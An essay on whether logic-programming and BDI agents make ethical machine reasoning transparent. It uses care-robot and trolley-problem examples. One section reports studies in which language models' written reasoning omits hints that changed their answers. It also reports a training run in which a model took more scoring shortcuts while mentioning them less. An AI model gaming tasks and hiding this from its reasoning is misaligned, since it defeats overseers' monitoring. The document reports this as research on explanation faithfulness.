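# Logic-programming and BDI agents as transparent ethical reasoners, and the difficulty of following long derivations

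## Logic programs, derivations and BDI agents

In machine ethics, a branch of artificial intelligence research, researchers try to build programs that take ethical considerations into account when choosing what to do. Some of these programs generalise from cases that human ethicists have judged, some simulate the consequences of each available action and score the results, and some deduce what to do from written rules. Logic programs and belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are two related families of program that work by deduction. A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer draws conclusions. A BDI agent chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to).

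Researchers who build such systems often expect them to be easier to explain than other AI, because the reasons for a decision are written in the program and resemble the reasons people give. Dennis and Fisher (2018) made this claim in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, but conceded that the derivations "can be complex to follow". A derivation is the chain or tree of rule applications that leads from facts to a conclusion, and a small one is easy to write out in full.

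### A care robot's rules

The following example is a constructed one, far smaller than any working system. A robot hands out medication in a residential home. It needs to settle when a resident's refusal of a dose obliges it to notify a nurse. Its program has two rules and three facts:

```
must_notify(P) if refuses(P,D), serious_harm_if_missed(D), not informed_refusal(P,D)
informed_refusal(P,D) if competent(P), told_risks(P,D)

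refuses(ann,d1)
serious_harm_if_missed(d1)
competent(ann)
```

Capital letters are variables, with P standing for any person and D for any dose. Commas mean "and". The part of a rule before "if" is its head, the part after "if" is its body, and a fact is a head with no body. In English, the rules are that the robot must notify the nurse about anyone who refuses a dose if missing that dose does serious harm and the refusal is not informed. A refusal counts as informed if the person is competent and someone has told her the risks.

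Does it follow that the robot must notify the nurse about Ann? The derivation runs like this:

1. Only one rule has must_notify in its head. Setting P to ann leaves three conditions to check.
2. The condition refuses(ann,D) matches the fact refuses(ann,d1), which fixes D as d1.
3. The condition serious_harm_if_missed(d1) is itself a fact.
4. The last condition is "not informed_refusal(ann,d1)", so the computer tries to derive informed_refusal(ann,d1). The rule for informed refusals needs competent(ann), which is a fact, and told_risks(ann,d1), which is neither a fact nor the head of any rule. The attempt fails, and because it fails the "not" condition holds.
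5. All three conditions hold, so must_notify(ann) follows.

Step 4 uses default negation, which treats a statement as false because the program cannot derive it. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022), which applies the same machinery to legal rules, notes that this is usually called the closed world assumption. Nobody has established that Ann is ignorant of the risks. A nurse may have explained them yesterday and forgotten to record the conversation, in which case the robot will call the nurse anyway. "Because Ann had not been told the risks" would therefore overstate the robot's reason, which is only that it has no record of anyone telling her. Many logic programming languages also offer strong negation, for statements explicitly represented as false, so a designer can write the rule to require explicit information that Ann has not been told.

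Default negation can also make a derivation longer. The computer can establish an ordinary condition by finding one route that succeeds, but to establish a "not" condition it has to check that every route fails. In a program with thirty rules about informed refusal, those checks could make up most of the derivation tree.

Now suppose that the nurse remembers and enters the missing fact:

```
told_risks(ann,d1)
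```

Step 4 now has the opposite result. Both conditions for an informed refusal hold, so the program derives informed_refusal(ann,d1) and the "not" condition fails. No other rule leads to must_notify, and Ann has refused no other dose, so the program no longer concludes that the robot must notify the nurse. Adding a fact removed a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic, where whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call reasoning in which new facts can remove conclusions nonmonotonic, and it suits ethical and legal rules because many of them state a general duty with exceptions.

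A reader can check a proof in classical logic line by line, without looking outside it. The derivation of must_notify(ann) holds only if nothing in the rest of the program yields an informed refusal, so the reader has to check that as well as the steps shown.

### Answer sets

Step-by-step derivation runs into trouble when "not" conditions go in a circle. Suppose, going back to the original three facts, that the robot has two people it could ring:

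```
call(nurse) if must_notify(ann), not call(daughter)
call(daughter) if must_notify(ann), not call(nurse)
```

Whether the robot should call the nurse depends on whether it should call the daughter, which in turn depends on whether it should call the nurse. The standard solution dates from 1988, when Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined stable models, also called answer sets. Lifschitz recounts in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that several researchers reached the idea independently in those years, in different forms. One of them, the philosopher Kit Fine, wanted to describe how negation works in the programming language Prolog. An answer set is a set of conclusions that the program supports consistently. The test for one starts with a candidate set of conclusions, removes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, deletes the "not" conditions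 from the remaining rules, and derives everything that then follows. If the result is exactly the candidate, the candidate is an answer set. A candidate in which the robot calls only the nurse passes, because the rule for calling the daughter is removed and the rule for calling the nurse applies. A candidate in which it calls only the daughter passes by symmetry. A candidate with both calls fails because both rules are removed and neither call follows, and a candidate with neither call fails because both calls follow. This program therefore has two answer sets. The original care-robot program has one, and a program containing only the rule "call(nurse) if not call(nurse)" has none.

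According to *Stable models and an alternative logic programming paradigm*, logic programmers were at first wary of the proposal because earlier approaches had given each program a single intended meaning, while this one allowed any number, including none. This turned out to be useful in answer set programming, where a programmer writes rules so that each answer set is one solution to a problem, such as a workable plan, and a program called a solver finds the answer sets. Under the definition in *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019), a conclusion follows from a program if it belongs to every answer set. In the example, must_notify(ann) does and call(nurse) does not. If the robot rings the nurse, the rules give a reason for ringing someone but not for choosing the nurse over the daughter.

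### From Bratman's philosophy to working agents

A logic program on its own only draws conclusions, but an agent has to act, keep acting while the world changes, and drop a course of action that no longer makes sense. The BDI model began as a philosophical account of how people manage this. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans that shape a person's later reasoning. He held that an intention is a distinct state of mind and does not reduce to a combination of beliefs and desires.

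This idea entered computing through an argument about limited time. If an agent recalculated the best course of action at every moment, the world would change while it calculated. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes an architecture in which an agent's existing plans reduce the reasoning it has to do. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of the day on the assumption that she will be there. Plans are also deliberately incomplete. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan merely to buy the book, since a credit card would do. The agent normally doesn't consider options that conflict with its current plans, but an override lets it do so when a problem or opportunity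 is sufficiently important.

An air-traffic system that sequences landing aircraft may fall behind events if it recomputes the whole sequence whenever the wind shifts, but it may go wrong if it never revises its first sequence. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) addresses this problem by giving the system a stored intention. Its example, OASIS, was then on trial at Sydney airport, using live radar data and running up to seventy or eighty agents at once. The sequencing agent kept to its chosen order until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time. A change in the wind did not make it reconsider if every aircraft could still meet its time. Explaining what a BDI agent is doing now may therefore require going back to a commitment it made earlier, based on beliefs it has since revised.

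A system can behave as if it had beliefs, desires and intentions without containing anything that corresponds to each. Rao and Georgeff chose to give each its own data structure, partly because this would be useful when the system had to communicate with people. Their evidence came from programmers working on an air-combat simulator, where replacing FORTRAN rules that modelled pilots' reasoning with BDI plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day. Those programmers knew the notation and chose the plans, so the result doesn't show how well someone affected by an agent's decision would follow its reasoning.

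### One reasoning cycle

In most BDI systems, programmers write the plans in advance and the agent chooses among them while it runs. A plan has three parts: a trigger (the kind of event it responds to), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be appropriate) and a body (the steps to carry out). The care robot could have two:

| Trigger | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
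| P refuses D | must_notify(P) | call the nurse; log the refusal |
| P refuses D | not must_notify(P) | log the refusal; offer the dose again later |

The cycle below follows the outline in *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, with details of the robot added for illustration.

When Ann pushes the cup away, the robot's sensors register the event, and the robot adds refuses(ann,d1) to its beliefs, which already include the other two facts and the two rules. Next it looks for plans whose trigger matches the event. Both plans match, with P as ann and D as d1, so the robot checks each plan's context condition against its beliefs. The condition must_notify(ann) holds, by the five-step derivation given above, so the plan to call the nurse is available and the plan to offer the dose again is not. The robot adopts the available plan, which becomes an intention. It then carries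 out the next step of that intention, calling the nurse, and leaves logging the refusal for a later cycle. The cycle begins again with whatever has happened in the meantime.

A step in a plan can itself be a goal, such as "reach the nurse", with separate plans for using the phone and the alarm. The robot treats this subgoal as a new event and puts the plan it adopts on top of the plan that called for it. An intention is therefore a stack of plans, each serving the one below. A goal-plan tree is a diagram of these goals and plans, including the alternative plans for each goal.

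Had told_risks(ann,d1) been among the robot's beliefs, the same event would have led to the other plan and nobody would have rung the nurse.

BDI programs overlap with logic programs in how they check context conditions. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, define a plan as a triple (τ, γ, β) of trigger, context condition and body. The robot adopts the plan when an event matches τ and the robot's beliefs B entail the context condition, written B ⊨ γ. In many BDI languages the beliefs can include if-then rules as well as facts, and a "not" in a plan's condition usually means default negation, as de Silva and colleagues report. The belief store is then a logic program, and the agent queries it to choose a plan.

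How much deduction this involves varies between systems. Rao and Georgeff ruled out using a general theorem prover to run an agent, because there is no limit on how long a proof could take, and they restricted beliefs to plain facts without implications. An agent built that way looks up its conditions and derives almost nothing. Where beliefs do contain rules, the derivation explains only why a plan is available. If two plans are available, the agent needs another way to choose between them, and the programmer's reasons for writing the plans appear nowhere in the agent.

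The link to logic also depends on the agent checking its plans' conditions by deduction, and newer agents need not do this. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys a fast-growing body of work that uses neural networks and language models for parts of the BDI cycle. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one such system, NatBDI, in which developers write plans in a restricted form of English and a language-inference model predicts whether the agent's beliefs entail a plan's condition. The agent's record would still list beliefs and plans in readable words, but the conclusion that a plan applies would come from a neural network, with no derivation to read.

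### Explicit ethical agents

A logic program or BDI agent is not necessarily an ethical reasoner. The usual vocabulary for ethical agents comes from the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), having first published the classification a year earlier. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a range of situations, works out what to do, and resolves conflicts between principles in a reasonable way. A full ethical agent does all this and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human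 does. A pill dispenser that locks after each dose would be an implicit agent. The care robot, with its rule about informed refusal, is a very modest explicit one, though Moor allowed that the boundary between the two may be a matter of degree.

Dennis and Fisher take Moor's classification to require that explicit agents be able to justify their choices. The 2007 text is looser. It mentions justification when describing full agents, and a summary of the four categories on the robotics site Robohub likewise reserves it for them. Moor did propose judging a robot's ethical competence by asking for its justifications and seeing whether they are as persuasive as those of a good human decision-maker. He thought this better than comparing the robot's verdicts with human ones, which settles little because people disagree about ethics. Moor also did not require explicit agents to use rules. *Four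 Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a later version of the essay for a general readership, allows that a robot might acquire its ethics by training a neural network. An explicit ethical agent therefore needs to be able to justify what it does to pass Moor's test, but not to count as an explicit agent.

Moor also recommended describing such robots in terms of beliefs and desires. This follows Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating a complex system as a rational agent because that is a convenient way to predict it. In Moor's example, a word processor corrects a spelling because it "believes" another is right. One can describe nearly any program this way, whatever is going on inside it. In a BDI agent, however, beliefs and desires are particular items in memory, so somebody can check there whether a statement such as "The robot believed Ann was competent" is false.

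### Inspectable, explained, understood

Transparency can mean that a system's reasoning is open to inspection, that the system produces an explanation, or that a person understands the decision as a result. These properties do not always occur together, but discussions of transparency tend to conflate them. Dennis and Fisher's account of what they call scrutability covers the first two, ranging from reading the design documents that set out a robot's ethical rules to extracting an explanation from the robot after it has acted.

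In the care robot's case, inspection means that an engineer can open the program and the log and find every rule and fact that led to the call. An explanation is something the robot would have to compose, such as "I called the nurse because Ann refused a dose, missing it could seriously harm her, and I have no record that anyone told her the risks." The robot would have to choose what to include. This version omits that Ann is competent, which played no part in establishing the duty to notify but would matter a great deal to a daughter wondering how to stop the calls. Understanding is the daughter's own grasp of the decision, which would let her work out that the calls would stop once a nurse explained the risks to Ann and recorded the conversation.

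People can often inspect a system's reasoning without understanding it. Answer set programs are fully open to inspection, yet *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) observes that users may have trouble following why a solver returned a particular result, since the program states what must hold and gives no order of steps. A system can also explain its decisions without being open to inspection. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes post-hoc methods, which generate an explanation without following the reasoning that led to the decision. Such an explanation may be clear and convincing but unfaithful, meaning that it does not report the reasoning that produced the decision.

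Turning inspection of a BDI agent into an explanation looks easy, because the agent can log its beliefs, goals and actions and select from the log when someone asks. Sado and colleagues call the process straightforward, but add that not every element in the log helps. They also cite an experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal in which the explanations people considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict what a system would do. Asking people whether they liked an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether they understood the decision.

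## The case for expecting these agents to be easier to explain

Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical machines in particular need to be explainable. People may put up with a satellite navigation system that picks strange routes without explanation, but they are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and can offer no reason for doing so. Dennis and Fisher point to ETHAN, a BDI agent for unmanned aircraft that they helped to build, as a design meant to meet this need. Its reasoning is "based upon logic programming", which in turn rests on "logical deduction using explicit rules". "While such derivations can be complex to follow," they write, "they are designed to mimic an account of human reasoning."

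The passage stops there, without evidence on how well people follow derivations. Spelled out, and with additions from other researchers, the case has four premises:

1. The program stores its reasons as statements that a person can read.
2. The derivation produces the decision, so an explanation drawn from it can be faithful.
3. People explain their own actions by beliefs, desires and preferences, and a BDI agent can do the same.
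4. Ethical rules have exceptions, and default negation expresses exceptions directly.

### Readable statements and large rule sets

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several meanings of transparency in a model. One is decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The care robot's program seems to have this property. An engineer can take any line, such as serious_harm_if_missed(d1), and say in English what it means, which is rarely possible for a single weight in a neural network.

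Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, make a stronger claim, that people find logic rules easy to comprehend. They use "explainable", "interpretable" and "comprehensible" interchangeably, so they go from readable rules to understandable decisions without a separate argument. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people correctly applied a definition that a computer had learned and written as a logic program, though applying one definition is a smaller task than following a long derivation.

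Lipton's strictest sense of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and step through every calculation needed to reach the output in reasonable time. He argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable by this standard, because an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out the decision by thought alone. The number of ethical rules also grows quickly. In a fairly simple case study that Dennis and Fisher mention, a robot chooses among six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medication, and its ethical principle already divides the possible comparisons between actions into 13 regions.

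The best reply is that a person asking about one decision, such as why the robot rang the nurse on Tuesday, needs only the derivation of that decision, not the whole model. Lipton himself notes that a decision tree can grow much faster than the path through it. A tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, but reaching any one of them takes only twenty answers.

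This reply is weaker for programs with default negation, where checking a single "not" condition may require reading much of the program. It also doesn't help a regulator deciding whether to approve the robot, since predicting its behaviour across many situations requires the whole rule set.

Designers can respond by keeping the model small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason. Ethical rules are harder to prune, because removing an exception to shorten them may leave a patient unprotected.

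Lipton's comparison with compact networks is also out of date. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve language models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, and no hand-written set of ethical rules comes near that size. But a rule set can be far easier to inspect than a language model and still be too long for a nurse who has only two minutes.

### What the names can hide

The care robot's derivation starts from refuses(ann,d1). If the robot recognises refusals with a camera and a trained image classifier, that fact is the output of a neural network, and it may be wrong. Ann may have pushed the cup away because the water was too hot.

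Lipton notes that decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret individually, and a readable name does not guarantee this. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a statement labelled "sugar_high", where a decision-tree algorithm has set an arbitrary threshold between high and low. Names can also be vague. The robot study with 13 regions counts both "readiness" and "good" as ethical features. Readiness relates mainly to how much charge the robot has, while "good" is far more abstract. A robot could explain in plain English that it chose an action because the action did the most good, but the listener would learn almost nothing about what the robot had measured.

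Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that researchers have neglected the problem of turning information about the world into logical statements. The systems in the case studies they surveyed either used very simple methods to do this or relied on an "oracle" that supplied the statements ready-made. The designers of one system, which vetoes unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons, assumed that accurate target discrimination was achievable and wrote the relevant information into the scenarios. Such demonstrations are poor evidence about the transparency of a robot that has to perceive things for itself.

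In the proposed architecture, "evidential reasoners", each specialised in one ethical feature, convert information about the available options into logical or equational form. An "ethical arbiter", which could be a logic program or a BDI agent, then reasons from those statements to a decision. Engineers can verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

This arrangement leaves perception as opaque as before, but it shows where the opaque part ends. The robot can report that it believed Ann had refused the dose, and a nurse who was in the room can say that the belief was false, even if the robot cannot explain how it formed that belief. Dennis and Fisher leave open whether the evidence should carry a degree of certainty. If so, the robot could also report, for example, that it had been only 60% sure.

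### Derivations and written reasoning

The second premise is about faithfulness, for which *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard. An explanation must include everything that made a real difference to the decision and correctly describe how those factors together produced it. Under the paper's test for relevance, a statement in the reasoning is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged.

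An engineer can run a similar test on the care robot by editing its facts. Removing refuses(ann,d1) stops the program from deriving must_notify(ann). The program still reaches that conclusion without competent(ann), because the absence of told_risks(ann,d1) already prevents it from deriving an informed refusal. A faithful explanation of the call therefore has to mention Ann's refusal but can leave out her competence.

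Language models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a derivation but may not show what drove the answer. Researchers test this by adding hints to questions. Young gave his twelve models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, some of which played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed the answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 39.7% of these cases for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. Three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so these figures depend partly on the method.

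Some models produce long "thinking" text before a shorter visible answer, and the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The visible answer didn't mention the hint in about two-thirds of them. In 55.4% of cases only the thinking text mentioned it, and in another 11.8% neither did.

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small run, not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. Signs of shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while the vocabulary associated with them fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model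 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

A logic program's derivation cannot differ from the basis of its decision in this way, because the steps produce the conclusion. But the user normally sees something shorter than the derivation, and the guarantee does not extend to it. Another component has to select steps and put them into words, and a designer could build it to leave out the embarrassing ones. Even honest selection involves a compromise, because, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues observe, the reliability and the interpretability of an explanation tend to conflict. For a complex machine learning model, they note, the most reliable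 explanation would be a detailed breakdown of its code, and the most interpretable might be a simplified and potentially misleading description. Answer set solvers add another complication, because a separate program typically reconstructs the justification of a result after the solver has finished. The premise therefore holds only in its modest form, that an explanation drawn from a derivation can be faithful.

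The contrast with language models has limits too. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can remain highly informative for monitoring a model even when it is not fully faithful. He also describes a method from Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, for example in the logic programming language Datalog, and running the program gives the answer. The reasoning is faithful by construction from the program onwards, but a language model still does the translation, and a hint could influence it without being detected. Young adds that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning where no such translation is feasible, which probably includes many ethical questions.

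### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The third premise draws on the work of Bertram Malle, a psychologist who studies how people explain behaviour. In his theory, people explain unintentional behaviour, such as a sneeze or a stumble, by its causes. They usually explain an intentional action by the person's reasons for choosing it. A reason can be a belief, a desire or a "valuing", Malle's term for attitudes such as liking or preferring something. If Ann's daughter visits on Sundays, she might explain that she wants to see her mother (a desire), thinks the home is quieter at weekends (a belief) and prefers the Sunday train (a valuing).

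*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) builds on this research and on earlier work in which Winikoff and his colleagues noted that the three concepts correspond naturally to the BDI model. Beliefs match the agent's beliefs, and desires match its goals. Valuings fit less neatly, because plan conditions alone do not determine which of two available plans the agent chooses. A designer who wants the agent to explain such a choice by a preference has to represent that preference somewhere.

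Malle's theory also covers explanations that cite what produced a person's reasons, such as her upbringing or culture. For a robot, the equivalent is usually a decision by its programmers. A daughter who asks why the robot gives more weight to missed doses than to her mother's privacy is asking for this kind of explanation, and the robot's beliefs and goals do not contain the answer.

An engineer can look up a BDI agent's goals. Agents whose workings nobody can inspect can also be explained in terms of desires, but those desires have to be inferred from behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a method in which an observer records what the agent does, proposes some desires it might have, and calculates how well the recorded behaviour fits them. This makes it possible to answer questions such as "What do you want to do now?" without access to the agent's program. Gimenez-Abalos and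 colleagues warn that attributing human-like motives to opaque agents from informal observation may be inaccurate and risks self-deception and harm, so they attach numerical measures of reliability to the desires they attribute.

A deeper objection is that BDI designers copied a philosophical account of rational action, not a psychology of inference. Dennis and Fisher are careful to say that the derivations mimic "an account" of human reasoning. Bratman's theory describes how commitments organise a person's planning, and Malle's describes how people explain actions to one another. Neither predicts whether a person can follow fifteen inference steps, three of which depend on something being impossible to derive. Following an explanation can therefore require an unfamiliar kind of thinking even when all its concepts are familiar.

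Lipton raises a related doubt about using people as the model. He argues that people have none of the forms of transparency he describes, and that their explanations of their own actions are unlikely to reveal how their brains work. An agent that explained itself as people do might therefore have the same faults.

An explanation can be useful without resembling what happens in a brain, and this answers both points. If the robot says that it wanted to prevent serious harm and believed that Ann had refused her dose, the daughter knows that the first is a desire and the second a belief, and she knows how to challenge each. That is a good reason to expect short explanations in these terms to be easy to understand, but only tests with readers can show whether long ones are too.

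### Rules with exceptions

Dyoub and colleagues base the fourth premise on what they call a common understanding that ethical rules are default rules, meaning that they tolerate exceptions. In answer set programming a rule has the general form

```
H if A1, ..., Am, not Am+1, ..., not An
```

The conclusion H holds if the first m statements hold and the program can safely assume that the rest are false. The care robot's duty to notify has this form, with informed refusal as the exception. In classical logic, the robot would need grounds for concluding that Ann's refusal was not informed before it could conclude that it had to call anyone.

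Default negation also lets designers add exceptions without rewriting the general rule. Suppose that the home decides to treat a refusal as informed if the resident has declined the drug in advance, in writing:

```
informed_refusal(P,D) if refused_in_writing(P,D)
```

The rule for must_notify does not change. But a reader who looks only at the general rule cannot tell how many exceptions it has, and each new exception lengthens the derivation.

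Some ethical conflicts do not consist of a rule and an exception. Dyoub and colleagues describe two advisory systems, MedEthEx for medical dilemmas and EthEl for the care of older people, based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that there are several duties, which can compete. The systems give each duty a weight and choose the action with the greatest weighted sum. Default negation does not make that sum easier to understand, and an explanation would have to include where the weights came from.

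Dyoub and colleagues also accept that experts can hardly write detailed rules for every possible situation. Their solution is to have a computer learn the missing rules through inductive logic programming. Given background knowledge B and a set of examples, the learning program looks for a set of rules H such that B and H together entail the positive examples (E⁺) and do not entail the negative ones (E⁻):

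B ∪ H ⊨ E⁺ and B ∪ H ⊭ E⁻

Dyoub and colleagues applied this method to customer service chatbots, where codes of ethics contain abstract principles but no intermediate rules for applying them. The learned rules are as readable as hand-written ones. But the computer selected them because they fit the examples, so they have no author who could explain the intent behind them. The researchers want competent judges or ethicists to determine the rules, or at least to approve by consensus any that a computer generates.

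### Clear reasoning from bad premises

Suppose that the managers of the home are tired of late calls and add another rule:

```
informed_refusal(P,D) if refuses(P,D), night_time
```

At two in the morning, Ann refuses a dose she badly needs. The robot derives that her refusal was informed and that it has no duty to call the nurse. The decision not to call would be indefensible, even though each step follows from the program and an explanation drawn from the derivation would be faithful and easy to read.

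Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that errors can arise both in implementing a given set of rules and in expressing the rules so that they reflect people's values. Formal verification can catch the first kind of error by checking that an agent obeys its stated policy. It would not flag the night-time rule, because the robot does exactly what the rule requires.

An explicit rule gives people something definite to object to. A relative who reads "the refusal counted as informed because it was night" knows at once what is wrong and whom to complain to. Lipton describes a model whose bad premise was harder to see. It predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because such patients had received more aggressive treatment in the past. Using the model to decide who needed treatment would have taken that care away from them. A doctor who saw "asthma lowers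 the risk" as a written rule would have had good reason to question it.

Lipton also suggests that for people to contest a decision, its explanation must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions and offer a natural way to challenge them and change the decision if they are false. The factual premises of a logic program meet this standard well. If someone did tell Ann the risks, a nurse can enter that fact and the conclusion changes. Ethical premises meet it less well, because no observation could show that serious harm matters more than an uninterrupted night. People can still argue about such a premise and rewrite the rule if they are persuaded, but they have to find it first, and the night-time rule is much easier to notice in a derivation of five steps than in one of five hundred.

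## What prototype ethical reasoners demonstrate

The ethical reasoners that researchers have built from logic programs and BDI agents are prototypes. Each handles a few scenarios that its designers chose, and the designers usually also supplied the facts and judged the output. The prototypes still show how explicit ethical reasoning runs, what records it leaves, and what an engineer can prove about it.

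### A trolley dilemma in nine lines

Saptawijaya and Pereira's *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* models dilemmas from moral philosophy, mostly versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, and intervening kills one. Their system, QUALM, can test an action against the doctrine of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end but forbids it as a means to that end.

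In one version, the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track where a heavy man is standing. The side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the man's body did not stop it. But the day is foggy, and the agent takes the side track to be straight. In the notation used earlier for the care robot, the program is:

```
run_sidetrack(X) if divert(X)
hit(X,Y) if run_sidetrack(X), on_sidetrack(Y)
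save_from(X) if sidetrack(straight), run_sidetrack(X)
save_from(X) if sidetrack(loop), hit(X,Y), heavy_enough(Y)
sidetrack(straight) if foggy
sidetrack(loop) if not foggy

foggy
on_sidetrack(man)
heavy_enough(man)
```

The program first uses abduction to find a way to achieve the goal save_from(trolley), which means it searches a list of permitted assumptions for ones that would make the goal true. Here the permitted assumptions are actions, including divert(trolley). Because foggy is a fact, sidetrack(straight) holds. Assuming divert(trolley) gives run_sidetrack(trolley), and the third rule then yields save_from(trolley). The second rule also yields hit(trolley,man).

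QUALM determines whether the man's death is a means or a side effect by evaluating the counterfactual that the rescue would have failed if the trolley had missed him. It keeps the decision to divert, removes hit(trolley,man), and tries to derive the goal again. The third rule does not include the man, so the five are still saved and the counterfactual is false. His death is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine permits diverting the trolley.

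When the fog lifts, sidetrack(loop) holds instead, and the five can be saved only through the fourth rule, which requires the trolley to hit someone heavy enough. Removing hit(trolley,man) now makes the rescue fail, so the death is a means and the doctrine forbids diverting. The change in weather reverses the verdict, and a reader can see why from the nine lines. The agent can also defend its earlier choice, because diverting was permissible given what it knew at the time.

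The next version adds only a few lines but is much harder to follow. The man on the track is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart off a bridge onto the side track, not knowing that a heavy man is inside. According to the chapter, hitting this man is instrumental in saving the five, because they would not have been saved otherwise. The printed rules appear to give the opposite answer. Under them, the cart is itself heavy enough and also lands on the track, so the fourth rule still derives the rescue after the man is removed. The program that the researchers ran may differ from the simplified one in print. Even so, the published account of the derivation disagrees with the published rules, which take up fewer than twenty lines.

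The chapter then justifies pushing the cart under the more permissive doctrine of triple effect, which allows a person to act because a harm will occur, but not in order to bring it about. A user who asks why an action was permissible therefore needs to know which doctrine the program applied. Saptawijaya and Pereira aim to show that logic programming can express these views, and they say they are not defending any doctrine or resolving the dilemmas. They check the results against positions in the philosophical literature and surveys of what most people judge permissible.

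The rules in force can also change while a program runs. In another example, a robot has to rescue a princess by fighting one of two guards. Its "utilitarian" rule requires a survival score above 0.6, so it picks the human ninja (0.7) over the giant spider (0.4). When the princess forbids killing humans, the robot has no acceptable plan and gives up. She then imposes a "knight" rule that she must be saved at any cost, and the robot fights the spider and loses. Explaining this last fight requires both the final derivation and a record of who changed the rules and when.

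A third program adds probabilities. It models a jury deciding whether someone seen on a footbridge deliberately pushed a man off it, given evidence about whether the suspect was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. The program returns a guilty verdict only if the probability of an intentional push reaches 0.95. A juror could read every rule without learning where the probabilities came from.

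### Rules and principles learned from cases

Saptawijaya and Pereira wrote their rules by hand. Dyoub and colleagues' customer service chatbots instead learn rules from cases. A human trainer supplies the facts of each case and an ethical verdict on it. A learning program called ILED generalises from the cases, and the system adds the resulting rules to its answer set program for use in similar cases later.

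Here is a constructed example. A trainer marks an answer as unethical because the chatbot praised a product as environmentally friendly when the customer had only asked about delivery times. The trainer accepts the same remark in reply to a question about the environment. From cases like these, a learner could arrive at:

```
unethical(A) if answer(A), environmental_claim(A), not relevant(A)
```

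The rule is short enough for a customer service manager to read and dispute. But a learned rule can only use features found in the trainer's facts or the background knowledge. If nobody recorded whether the environmental claims were true, the system will accept a false claim as long as it is relevant, and its explanation will not show that truth was never considered.

Dyoub and colleagues chose this kind of learning partly because it can work with few examples, and judged cases are scarce in ethics. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, extends the idea to robots that learn while supervised by a human "ethical teacher". The 2020 overview of the chatbot work argues at length that logical rules are comprehensible, but reports no test of whether trainers or customers understood the rules the system learned.

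GenEth, built by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns a principle for comparing two actions from the judgements of professional ethicists. According to Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey, the system scores each action on ethical features such as privacy and patient safety, then subtracts one action's scores from the other's. Suppose a robot can enter a bathroom to check on a patient or wait outside, and entering is three points worse for privacy and one point better for safety. Those differences are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The learned principle uses inequalities to divide the space into regions, and the region containing the point determines which action the robot should prefer.

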